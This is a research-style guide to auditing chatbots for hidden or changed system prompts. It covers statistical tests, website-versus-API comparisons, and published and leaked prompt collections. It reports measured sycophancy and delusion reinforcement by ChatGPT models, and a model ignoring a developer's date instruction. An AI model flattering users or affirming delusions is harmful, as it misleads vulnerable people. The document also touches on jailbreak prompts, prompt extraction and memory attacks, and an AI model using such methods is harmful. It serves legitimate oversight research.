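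AgentProv, the test by Wang and colleagues that compares tool choices, works similarly. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names, and counts how often the model picks each one. The exact-match kernel suits this data because there are only a few possible answers. With 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in its main experiment and raised no false alarms when it compared each of the 36 models with itself.

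| Test | What the investigator needs | API answers per check | Changes tried in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a reference endpoint or an earlier date | 250 | Quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning, other models; later, by other researchers, system prompts |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the model | 100 | Quantization, fine-tuning, other models, jailbreak prompts |
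| B3IT | Control of the temperature, and a visible first token | 15 | Altered weights only |
| Fixed-choice questions | A trusted endpoint for the same model | 250 | Other models, altered configurations |
| AgentProv | An API that accepts tool definitions | 1,000 | Other models, system prompts |

A visitor to Norvale's website cannot meet most of these requirements, because she cannot set the temperature or define tools. She can still collect answers on two dates, by hand or with a script, and compare them.

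### How the tests respond to a changed prompt

B3IT's controlled experiments did not include a changed system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues list prompt edits among the changes that providers make, and new text at the start of the input would probably change the outcome of a near-tie, but they did not measure how often. Zhu and colleagues tested three hidden prompts on two models, but all three were jailbreaks, texts written to make a model ignore its safety training. The researchers mixed answers from the altered and unaltered versions in every proportion from none to all. On average, the uniformity test detected the change 86% to 90% of the time, and the string-kernel test 75% to 82%. A jailbreak is designed to change a model's behaviour dramatically, so these results are little guide to how often the tests would detect a discreet instruction.

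The AgentProv experiments are more informative because they included ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five small open models fixed and added one of three system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They compared each version with the same model without a system message.

| Test | Single space | Short sentence | Customer-service prompt | Total |
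|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

Wang and colleagues count every rejection here as a false alarm because they want to know whether a provider has swapped the model. For someone looking for a hidden prompt, the same rejections are successful detections, and AgentProv is the worst of the three tests because it was designed to be insensitive to prompts. But Model Equality Testing rejected almost as often for a single space as for a full set of instructions, so it can detect that the input has changed but not whether the change matters.

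*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts Prompt Detective to detect political and religious slant. Levin and colleagues had designed Prompt Detective to show whether someone had copied a company's system prompt. It converts each answer into an embedding, averages the embeddings for each batch and measures the cosine similarity between the two averages. A permutation test then shuffles the answers to each question separately. Kröger and Barkett mainly changed the questions, having GPT-4o write five open-ended ones on the subject where they expected a slant.

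Some of the altered prompts gave the model a religious belief. Others made it believe a particular conspiracy theory and told it to let the belief guide its answers without mentioning it. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the test detected 407 of 417 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 183 comparisons between identical prompts. The questions used with the conspiracy-theory prompts were about politics in general rather than the theory, so an instruction can affect answers well outside its own subject.

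They also inserted a conservative Christian outlook into the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4. The test flagged the change in all 37 comparisons and raised no false alarms in 13 controls. They wrote only one altered version, so the 37 detections show only that the test reliably detects this particular edit.

Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that their test may react to differences that do not matter. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt produced detectable shifts. The likelihood ratio from the main experiments, (407/417)/(5/183) or about 36, applies only when the alternative to a slanted prompt is an identical one. If the alternative is that the company corrected a spelling mistake, the ratio could be close to 1.

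### Matching prompts from ordinary conversations

All these tests depend on repeating questions under controlled conditions. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to identify models and prompts from normal conversation, which is closer to what a website visitor can do.

The researchers used six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, two sizes of gpt-oss, Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. They wrote 20 base prompts that each set a manner of speaking, such as concise, empathetic or Socratic. For five of these, they also wrote four variants each: two paraphrases, a summary of at most two sentences, and a version with only the first and last sentences. Another language model, called the detective, then talked to every combination of model and prompt about 70 topics, mostly in customer service and negotiation, producing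 240,000 conversations.

They first tried to identify the model or prompt from a known list. A simple classifier that used word frequencies, punctuation and sentence length identified the right model 98% of the time, and it told the two sizes of gpt-oss apart with 95% accuracy. Prompts were harder to identify. Given two candidates, the classifier chose correctly 91.4% of the time on average, but with many candidates the accuracy of the team's fine-tuned language model did not get much above 63%.

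Results also depended on how much the prompts differed. The classifier distinguished a prompt from its summary almost 99% of the time. For a paraphrase, or for a version with only the first and last sentences, accuracy fell below 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. If a company rewords its prompt without changing the meaning, the change is therefore harder to detect. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each candidate prompt, and companies write new prompts all the time.

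The second task avoids that requirement. White and colleagues trained a cross-encoder, a classifier that takes two conversations together and estimates whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They trained it on 15 of the base prompts and tested it on the other five. In the non-matching test pairs, the two agents ran the same model and differed only in their prompts, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the model.

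| Conversations per agent | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

The cross-encoder still reached an AUC of 0.75 on single pairs when it was trained on three of the models and tested on the other three. Changing the topic, the temperature or the detective lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered it by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. Model Equality Testing scored only 0.60 on single pairs, but this was not a fair test because the method is designed for repeated answers to the same questions.

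White and colleagues also collected 50 conversations from each of five airlines' public chatbots in August 2026. They removed the airlines' names, replaced destinations and flight details, and left out each chatbot's opening turn. The cross-encoder still recognised conversations from the same airline with an AUC of 0.87, or 0.93 when it combined its results for many short passages. This is good evidence that it works on real products, but it doesn't show that it recognises their prompts, because the chatbots may also differ in their models, documents and tools, and it could be detecting any of these instead.

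None of the experiments tested a long prompt with one sentence added. The base prompts differ from one another in tone throughout, so every reply carries some evidence of which one is in use. An added line about coaches would affect far fewer replies.

### What the error rates are worth

An AUC does not tell an investigator how much to believe a particular verdict. For that she needs the error rates at a chosen threshold. With 50 conversations per agent, one threshold in the paper correctly matches 76.1% of pairs from the same agent and wrongly matches 7.3% of pairs from different ones. The likelihood ratio for a match is

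0.761 / 0.073 = 10.4

Suppose an investigator compares 1,000 pairs of scam accounts, of which 1% run the same agent. On average, the classifier flags 7.6 of the 10 genuine matches and 72 of the other 990 pairs, so just under 10% of the flagged pairs are genuine. A flagged pair is about ten times more likely to be a match than a randomly chosen pair, but it is still probably not a match.

The railway customer would be looking for the opposite verdict, that February's conversations and March's came from different agents. Its likelihood ratio is

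(1 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.761) = 0.927 / 0.239 = 3.9

This is much weaker evidence, because the classifier mistakes the same agent for a different one almost a quarter of the time. If she began with a 20% probability that the agent had changed, the verdict would raise it to 49%.

The true figures may be better. Another table in the same appendix gives a match rate of 89.9% for 50 conversations with 0.96% false matches, a likelihood ratio of 94, which would raise a prior of 1% to almost 50%. The two results are hard to reconcile, because a looser threshold that allows more false matches should not produce fewer true ones. They may come from different ways of combining the 50 scores. Until that is clear, the lower ratio is safer to use.

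### Why general questions miss a narrow instruction

Suppose Norvale's prompt tells the chatbot to say that trains are running normally if anyone asks about the strike, and that one customer question in 500 concerns the strike. An investigator who doesn't know about this instruction sends 300 questions chosen at random from those that customers ask. The probability that none of them triggers it is

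(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ = 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half the time, her data will contain no trace of the instruction's effect. She would need to ask about 1,500 questions to have a 95% chance of triggering the instruction at least once.

Triggering it once is also not enough for a two-sample test to detect it. The MMD that Gao and colleagues use is an average over the test questions. If one question in 500 has a discrepancy of 0.32, as in the train-and-coach example, and the others have none, the average is 0.32/500, or 0.00064. Ordinary variation in the other 499 answers would hide a difference that small.

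Questions on the right subject solve this problem. If the instruction affects half of all questions about disruption, an investigator who asks ten of them would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But the investigator has to suspect the subject in advance. Kröger and Barkett's method has the same limitation. It worked with five questions because they were already looking for religious or political slant.

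This arithmetic assumes that the instruction has no effect on other answers, which may not be true. The experiments with a single space and with typing errors suggest that almost any edit to a prompt can shift a model's wording slightly. A sensitive test might therefore detect the strike instruction even if none of its questions mention the strike. That would make general questions more useful for detecting a change, but it would not help the investigator find the instruction, because the shift in wording would look the same if Norvale had added a harmless line about luggage.

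### What a rejected null hypothesis supports

Rejecting the null hypothesis supports only the claim that a difference exists. Miao and colleagues write that their test alone cannot determine whether a discrepancy comes from a different model, retrieved documents, tools or some other part of the service. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating a rejection as proof of misconduct.

Their data from nine commercial endpoints give a rough idea of how little a rejection adds to the insertion claim. Five of the endpoints reported more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggested hidden text, and four did not. Model Equality Testing rejected all five in the first group and three of the four in the second. Treating the token counts as correct, the likelihood ratio for hidden text is

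(5/5) / (3/4) = 1.33

Nine endpoints are too few for a precise figure, and three of the five had only about one extra token, which is more likely a formatting difference than an instruction. But a test that reacts to almost everything would probably produce this result.

Using two tests together gives slightly more information. In 9 of the 15 cases in the experiment with added system messages, Model Equality Testing rejected and AgentProv did not. A swapped model never produced this combination in AgentProv's main experiment, because AgentProv rejected every pair of different models. The combination is therefore evidence against a swap, but only weak evidence of a hidden prompt, since it also appeared at two of the four endpoints with no extra tokens.

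A small p-value doesn't show that a difference is important. Zhu and colleagues found that the string-kernel test rejected one company's Mistral endpoint every time. The API left out the space at the start of each answer, which put every character in the wrong position. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

For many chatbots, the null hypothesis is not strictly true from one day to the next. Norvale's system prompt includes the date, so the model receives different text each day. With enough answers and a sensitive enough test, the customer could reject the null hypothesis between any day and the next, even if nobody at Norvale had edited the prompt.

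## Comparing a chatbot's public interface with its API

An investigator who finds a difference between two sets of answers can narrow down the cause by comparing the chatbot's website with the API for the same model, because the API lets her choose the system prompt.

### The three-way comparison

A tester sends each question many times to the website, to the API with no system prompt, and to the API with a published or leaked copy of the website's system prompt.

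Norvale has no API of its own, so suppose the railway customer knows which model its chatbot uses and queries that model's API. She asks the same question 50 times on Norvale's website, 50 times through the API with no system prompt, and 50 times through the API with the contractor's copy of Norvale's prompt. She includes the train and coach fares in the question so that the model does not have to search for them. The coach is mentioned in 3 of the website answers, 41 of the API answers without a system prompt, and 5 of the API answers with Norvale's prompt.

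| Comparison | Share of answers mentioning the coach | What the gap would measure if nothing else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Website and bare API | 6% and 82% | The effect of the real hidden prompt |
| Prompted API and bare API | 10% and 82% | The effect of the copied prompt |
| Website and prompted API | 6% and 10% | How far the copy falls short of the real prompt |

The gaps add up:

website − bare API = (prompted API − bare API) + (website − prompted API)

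−76 points = −72 points − 4 points

In this invented case, the copied prompt accounts for nearly all of the gap. The 72-point difference between the API with the prompt and the API without it is the most trustworthy figure, because the customer changes only the prompt. The other two comparisons involve the website, which may also differ from the API in its model version, settings, tools and filters.

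### Seven chatbots and their APIs

Wang and colleagues, who divided a chatbot's path from question to reply into nine layers, compared website and API answers from two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks. Six of these cover general abilities such as arithmetic and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each system answered every question five times on the website and five times through the API.

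The researchers turned off memory, and in ChatGPT and Claude they also turned off tools. Gemini had no switch for web search, so they asked it not to search, in the same words on the website and the API. Their software held each question until every session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds, so the model was unlikely to be updated between the website's answer and the API's. The software also typed the questions instead of pasting them, because one website turned long pasted text into a file attachment.

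Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than on the websites, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The APIs were also more consistent, with two runs on the same question either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites.

The results behind these averages vary widely across the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. After a correction for the number of tests, the API scored significantly higher in 40 of them and the website in 2. The largest gap was on the sycophancy test, which uses pairs of forum posts about a dispute, one by a writer who is in the right and one by a writer who is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6% of pairs through the API but only 44.2% on the website.

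GPT 5.4 Thinking scored an average of 5.0 points lower on the website than on the API. That is slightly more than the average absolute difference between GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant on the API (4.5 points). Someone who tests only the API could therefore misjudge the website by as much as if they had tested a different version of the model.

All this is good evidence that the public interface and the API behave differently, but it does not show that a hidden prompt causes the difference. To test that, Wang and colleagues added system prompts to the API.

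### What happened when the researchers added the prompts

Copies of the system prompt were circulating for five of the seven systems, giving 45 system-benchmark pairs across the nine benchmarks. When these copies were added to the API runs, run-to-run agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

This result fits the idea that hidden prompts make the websites less consistent, but it has other possible explanations. Wang and colleagues did not try an irrelevant prompt of the same length, so any long text might have had the same effect. The five website runs also came from a pool of accounts, and differences between accounts could have lowered the websites' agreement.

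The prompts had much less effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that the mean absolute gap between website and API went from 6.5 points without the prompts to 6.4 with them. It is unclear how they calculated these figures, since a plain average of the 45 absolute gaps in their results table gives 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. Either way, the prompts did not bring the API noticeably closer to the websites on average.

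Although the average stayed the same, the prompts changed the score a great deal in some combinations, as these six examples show.

| System and benchmark | Bare API | Prompted API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, working out what a sentence refers to | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
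| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, working out what a sentence refers to | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, completing everyday scenes | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

In the first two rows, the copied prompt reproduces the website's score almost exactly. In the third it moves the score in the right direction but too far, and in the fourth it moves it the wrong way. In the fifth row it barely changes the 19-point gap, so something else probably causes most of that gap.

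In the last row, the copied prompt lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's API score by 25 points, yet the website, which supposedly has the same prompt, scored slightly higher than the API with no system prompt. Either the copy was wrong or the website used the text differently. This combination also has a large effect on the plain average gap, which would have fallen from 3.9 points to 3.6 without it. Across all 45 combinations, the gap shrank in 28 and grew in 17.

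Wang and colleagues could not be sure their copy of the system prompt was complete and up to date, and even if it was, it might work differently on the API. If the prompt includes rules for tools that the API request doesn't provide, the model receives instructions it cannot follow. OpenAI also ranks developers' text below system messages, so a copied prompt may have lower priority than the original.

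*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots' memory, also had to rely on an approximate copy of a system prompt. It based its version of Claude Sonnet 4.6's prompt mainly on text extracted from Claude Opus 4.6. That text was 252,127 characters long, and the study shortened it because running the full version many times was too expensive.

The failure to close the accuracy gap is therefore only weak evidence that a hidden prompt didn't cause it. Suppose an imperfect copy of the prompt would fail to close the gap 60% of the time if the real prompt caused it, and 95% of the time if something else did. These figures are guesses, but they give a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, in favour of another cause. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the prompt was responsible would lower that to 39%.

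Wang and colleagues also varied the API's sampling settings on two of the benchmarks, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight sets of trials. Changing how much the model reasoned before answering made a significant difference in one of eight sets, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. With only three runs per setting, the tests could have missed small effects, but these settings are unlikely to explain a gap of 19 or 28 points.

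### Long conversations about delusions

A hidden prompt may affect tone and advice more than it affects answers to benchmark questions, which are short and have right answers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's website with its API in conversations about conspiracy theories, mania and similar subjects. The study used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for every combination of model (ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5) and interface (website or API). Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was open to strange ideas. For the website conversations, research assistants copied the messages between the two models by hand.

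Two assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. Harmful behaviours included flattery and treating a delusion as true, and protective ones included disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. The table shows the average total per reply, with the standard error in brackets.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Protective behaviours |
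|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. The evidence for the first difference is much stronger. ChatGPT-4o's difference in harmful behaviours is 5.3, with a standard error of about 2.0 if the conversations are independent. ChatGPT-5's is 0.3 (standard error 0.8), which could easily be chance. Its difference in protective behaviours, 1.8 (standard error 1.0), is borderline.

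The gap also depended on how long a conversation had lasted. From the first turns, ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes more through the API than through the public interface, but after about turn 15 the two were similar. A test that asked one question per chat would have found a larger difference than a test of late replies.

Kirgis and colleagues did not add a system prompt to the API, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gap a prompt would explain. They also accessed the API through OpenRouter, which adds another company between the researchers and the model.

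Testing the website now and the API later can give a misleading comparison, because a model's behaviour may change in between. An earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, put the same 14 opening messages to ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch. ChatGPT-5 then showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, with the same model grading the replies, its protective behaviour was far more common than its harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal.

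The name of the ChatGPT-5 endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, had stayed the same. But according to OpenAI's documentation, it points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using, so OpenAI may have updated the model. Someone who tested the website in August and this endpoint in October could easily have mistaken an update for the effect of a hidden prompt.

### Whether websites moderate more than APIs

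In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in moderation (refusals, warnings and missing detail) between chatbots' websites and their APIs. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects such as religion, politics and hate speech to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through each model's website and once through its API. Two of the researchers then judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, as did GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

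| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites consistently apply stricter moderation. Every judge's verdicts lean that way, but only Claude's are clearly beyond chance. If GPT-4o had picked at random whenever it found a difference, it would have produced a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. The human verdicts are even closer to what random picks would produce.

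Claude's verdicts are hard to rely on alone because they matched the human verdicts on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which rated each reply individually, marked 86% of ChatGPT's website replies and 26% of its API replies as moderated. For Gemini, the rate was lower on the website (78%) than through the API (89%).

The design has other weaknesses. The researchers collected only one reply per statement and route, so they could not measure how much replies to the same statement vary on the same website. They included no harmless statements, so a general difference in style could look like moderation. They also told the chatbots to act as an expert, using the system prompt in the API but the user's message on the websites, and this difference may itself have changed the answers.

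The website and API replies differed much more clearly in length. Gemini's replies averaged 2,333 characters through the API and 1,746 on the website, while ChatGPT's website replies were about twice as long as its API replies. The two routes therefore produced different answers, but the evidence that the websites apply a stricter policy is weak.

Other behaviour does not follow a simple pattern either. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both their websites and their APIs. The API versions scored lower on hostility, although the researchers had thought the websites might have stronger safety restrictions.

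### Other reasons for a gap

A chatbot's website and its API may run different models even when the model names match. Wang and colleagues call this a central limitation of their study.

A provider may also route some messages to a different model. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might move users in sensitive situations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this routing applied to API requests. This routing could explain much of their result for ChatGPT-4o, since their test conversations were about such situations. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed more protective than harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania and psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracy theories. The routing may have responded to signs of mental illness, or the model itself may treat the subjects differently.

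Companies also test different prompts or models on some users. To look for differences between accounts, Wang and colleagues asked the 200 social-bias questions three times from each of three accounts per provider. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, one ChatGPT account scored 90.7%, while the other two scored 93.9% and 93.8%. That difference is larger than the 2.5-point gap between ChatGPT's website and API on the same benchmark, so it is worth investigating further.

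Three accounts are also too few to find an experiment that affects a small share of users. If a company tries a new prompt on 10% of accounts, the probability that three randomly chosen accounts all miss it is

(1 − 0.10)³ = 0.73

An investigator would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one that has the new prompt.

Filters are another possible cause. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which discusses audits of chatbots before elections, distinguishes moderation trained into the model from moderation applied on top of it. The second kind may replace an answer with a standard notice that the chatbot can't respond to the topic. If every refusal is worded identically, a filter is more likely than a hidden prompt, because a model instructed to refuse will usually vary its wording.

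On ChatGPT's website, OpenAI appears to run both the user's message and the reply through a moderation program, according to earlier research cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). OpenAI also offers moderation programs through its API, so an investigator can run her own API questions and answers through one to see which it flags. However, the website may use a different version or threshold.

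### Hidden text on the API itself

The three-way comparison assumes that the bare API has no hidden prompt, but for some OpenAI models this is false. OpenAI confirmed in the thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* on its forum that it added a sentence stating the model's knowledge cutoff to developers' system messages for GPT-4o mini. It said that it normally wants developers to control everything the model sees, but that the model made more mistakes about recent events without this sentence.

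The current date that Willison obtained from GPT-5 shows that OpenAI was adding text to that model's input too. Other users have posted longer versions of the text. One version tells GPT-5 to avoid heavy formatting because developers may display its answers in software that can't handle it, according to the forum thread *TO OPENAI*. Another sets the default wordiness of answers at 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Willison could not extract this text, but when he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it answered "about 3/10". A model choosing at random from 1 to 10 would say 3 one time in ten, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, and less if a model that makes up a setting tends to choose a low number.

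Hidden text can also override the developer's instructions. In February 2026, a developer in the thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* told several models to behave as though it were 6 February. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini answered that it was 12 February, so testing only GPT-5.2 would have missed the problem.

This matters for Wang and colleagues' results because the version of GPT-5.4 they used as a baseline may also have had hidden text. Users in the thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* report that the same version gave a wrong knowledge cutoff date and cited its system prompt as the source. This evidence is weaker than that for GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 because it relies on the model's description of its own prompt, and one user replied that GPT models are often wrong about such dates.

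The content of the hidden text could directly affect benchmark results. A user posted what appears to be the hidden text for GPT-5.2, which includes instructions to be concise and avoid sycophantic flattery. If GPT-5.4 had a similar instruction on the API but not on the website, that might explain its better sycophancy score on the API. But it could not explain the whole pattern, because GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better on the website, and Claude and Gemini, which had no text from OpenAI, also showed large gaps between the website and the API.

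If the bare API contains hidden text, comparing it with the prompted API still measures the effect of adding the copied prompt to that text. But the prompted API then has two sets of instructions, which may conflict, while the website may have only one. A remaining gap between the website and the prompted API could therefore come from the API's hidden text.

### A practical protocol

An investigator can reduce most of these problems, although she can't remove them all.

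1. Choose the questions and the method of scoring before looking at any answers. Include questions on the suspected subject and harmless ones that the prompt should not affect.
2. Find out what the bare API already contains, by asking for the date and comparing the reported input tokens with the expected number. Use a fixed version name instead of one that ends in "latest".
3. Turn off memory and tools where possible, and start a new chat for every question. If an instruction has to go into the user's message on the website, put it there on the API too.
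4. Send each question to the website, the bare API and the prompted API at the same time. Save the full replies, with the time, account and model name.
5. Repeat the baselines. Compare one batch of website answers with another from the same website, and do the same for the API. A gap between the website and the API means little if two batches from the website differ just as much.
6. Add and remove the copied prompt in turn, several times. If the behaviour appears whenever the prompt is present and disappears whenever it is absent, a model update that happened during the test is an unlikely explanation.
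7. Try the prompt without the suspicious sentence, and try an unrelated prompt of about the same length. The first helps to show whether that sentence matters, and the second whether any long text would have the same effect.
8. Use several accounts and repeat the test on another day.

The number of answers she needs depends on the size of the gap. Fifty from each place are plenty for a gap like the one in the Norvale example. She would need roughly 1,400 independent answers from each place to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.4 points when accuracy is about 90%.

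She must also allow for the number of comparisons. If she runs 63 tests at the 5% level and there are no real differences, she should expect

63 × 0.05 = 3.15

false alarms. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test to 0.05/63, or about 0.0008. In Wang and colleagues' results, 26 of the 63 differences pass that threshold, but such a strict rule also discards many real ones.

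Wang and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences that pass. To apply it, the investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*p*(*k*) ≤ 0.05 × *k*/63

where *p*(*k*) is the *k*-th smallest. She then accepts that difference and all those with smaller p-values. In Wang and colleagues' results, the 42nd p-value is 0.024, below its limit of 0.033, while the 43rd is 0.036, just above its limit of 0.034, and none of the later ones passes. So 42 differences count as significant, of which about two might be false alarms.

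The correction works only if the investigator counts every test she ran. If she tries 63 subjects, finds three on which the website and the API seem to differ, and reports only those three, her readers cannot know that chance alone would have produced about as many.

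## Published system prompts and how far they can be checked

A three-way comparison is only as good as the copy of the system prompt that the investigator gives to the API. The obvious source is the company that runs the chatbot, and a few companies publish their prompts. A published prompt is much better evidence for the authorship claim than an extracted one, because the company has acknowledged the text as its own. But readers still have to trust that the chatbot receives that text and that nothing important is missing from it.

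### What the companies publish

Anthropic has published system prompts for the Claude apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of eight companies by a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Each model now has its own page with dated entries. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, has entries for 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. These entries include safety instructions one might expect a company to withhold, such as rules on weapons, malicious software and self-harm. They also name Anthropic's mid-conversation reminders but don't give their wording.

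New prompts appear quickly. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, the launch date given in the company's *Release notes* (2026). Willison wrote about the prompt the next day, so it was public by then.

Anthropic publishes only some of its system prompts. It states on its system prompts page that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. An apparently older copy of the page lacks this statement, so its readers could easily have thought that every chat used the published text. Willison points out that Anthropic does not publish prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work.

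xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after two incidents that it blamed on unauthorised changes. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, its repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, covered the Grok app and the Grok bot on X. It also included the text that xAI adds to requests through its API, which Anthropic's pages on its app prompts do not cover. But xAI's GitHub page showed in September 2026 that the prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other repositories that month. xAI has released new Grok models since then, so the published prompts are probably out of date. This may be why Willison described Anthropic in April 2026 as the only major lab that publishes its chatbots' prompts.

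| Company | What it publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for each Claude model in its apps, with dated revisions | Versions for other chats, tool instructions, the wording of reminders, Claude Code, Cowork |
| xAI | Prompts for the Grok app, the bot on X and the API, up to November 2025 | Any later changes |
| OpenAI and Google | The source code of their coding tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | The prompts of ChatGPT and Gemini |
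| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No prompts for their leading models, as of November 2025 | Everything |

A company that doesn't publish its system prompts isn't necessarily trying to keep them secret. In 2025, Willison thought OpenAI had mostly stopped trying to prevent people from extracting its prompts.

### What the changes reveal

A dated history lets readers see what a company changed and when. The Fable 5.1 prompt, for example, has a long new section that forbids reproducing song lyrics. Willison noticed that it appeared within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and doubted that this was a coincidence. The published text shows that the instruction exists, but readers can still only guess why Anthropic added it.

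The Opus 5 entries contain changes that would have been hard to find by asking general questions. Between July and October, Anthropic added a rule that Claude should not give a dose of a children's medicine from memory if it can't look up the product's label. The November entry, dated six days after the US midterm elections, added a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote. An investigator can test such changes by running the same model through the API with the old prompt and then the new one.

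She also needs to know that the company has not rewritten old entries. Willison's archive helps, because a program checks Anthropic's pages once a day and records any changes. If Anthropic altered an old entry, the archive would still have the earlier text. The dates in such an archive need care, because whoever records a change in Git, the software that GitHub uses to track changes, can choose its date. To make the prompts easy to compare, Willison created an artificial Git history and set the date of each change to the date on Anthropic's page, which he openly states. A copy saved by an independent web archive is better evidence of when a text was public.

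### Unofficial collections

Volunteers collect the prompts that companies do not publish. One of the best-known collections, covered by the Washington Post in May 2026, belongs to Ásgeir Thor Johnson. Its prompts ranged from about 2,300 to 27,000 words. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks*, a directory entry for the collection, lists prompts for recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and reports that 70,000 GitHub users have marked it as a favourite. The collection's popularity is not evidence that the texts are accurate, and most readers cannot check them.

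In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to check such texts before studying them. They took the prompts of 88 commercial products from six GitHub collections, including 14 from Johnson's. The collections' maintainers told the team that they extract each prompt several times in separate chats and look for consistency. This is the agreement check that JustAsk uses, and it has the same weakness.

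The second check compared the collections with each other. For two copies of a prompt, the overlap is

overlap = 2 × matched characters / (characters in the first copy + characters in the second)

Only 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart in another collection. Of these, 22 had an overlap above 70%, 12 were above 90%, and 8 were nearly identical (identical copies score 100%). Three quarters of the 88 prompts therefore had either no counterpart or an overlap of 70% or less, yet Lin and colleagues describe the overlap as high and conclude that it shows their data are reliable.

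A low overlap doesn't mean that a prompt is false. Their copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt has 102,000 characters, while another collection has a version of 237,000 that includes the full tool descriptions. Even if the longer version contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap would be only

2 × 102 / (102 + 237) = 60%

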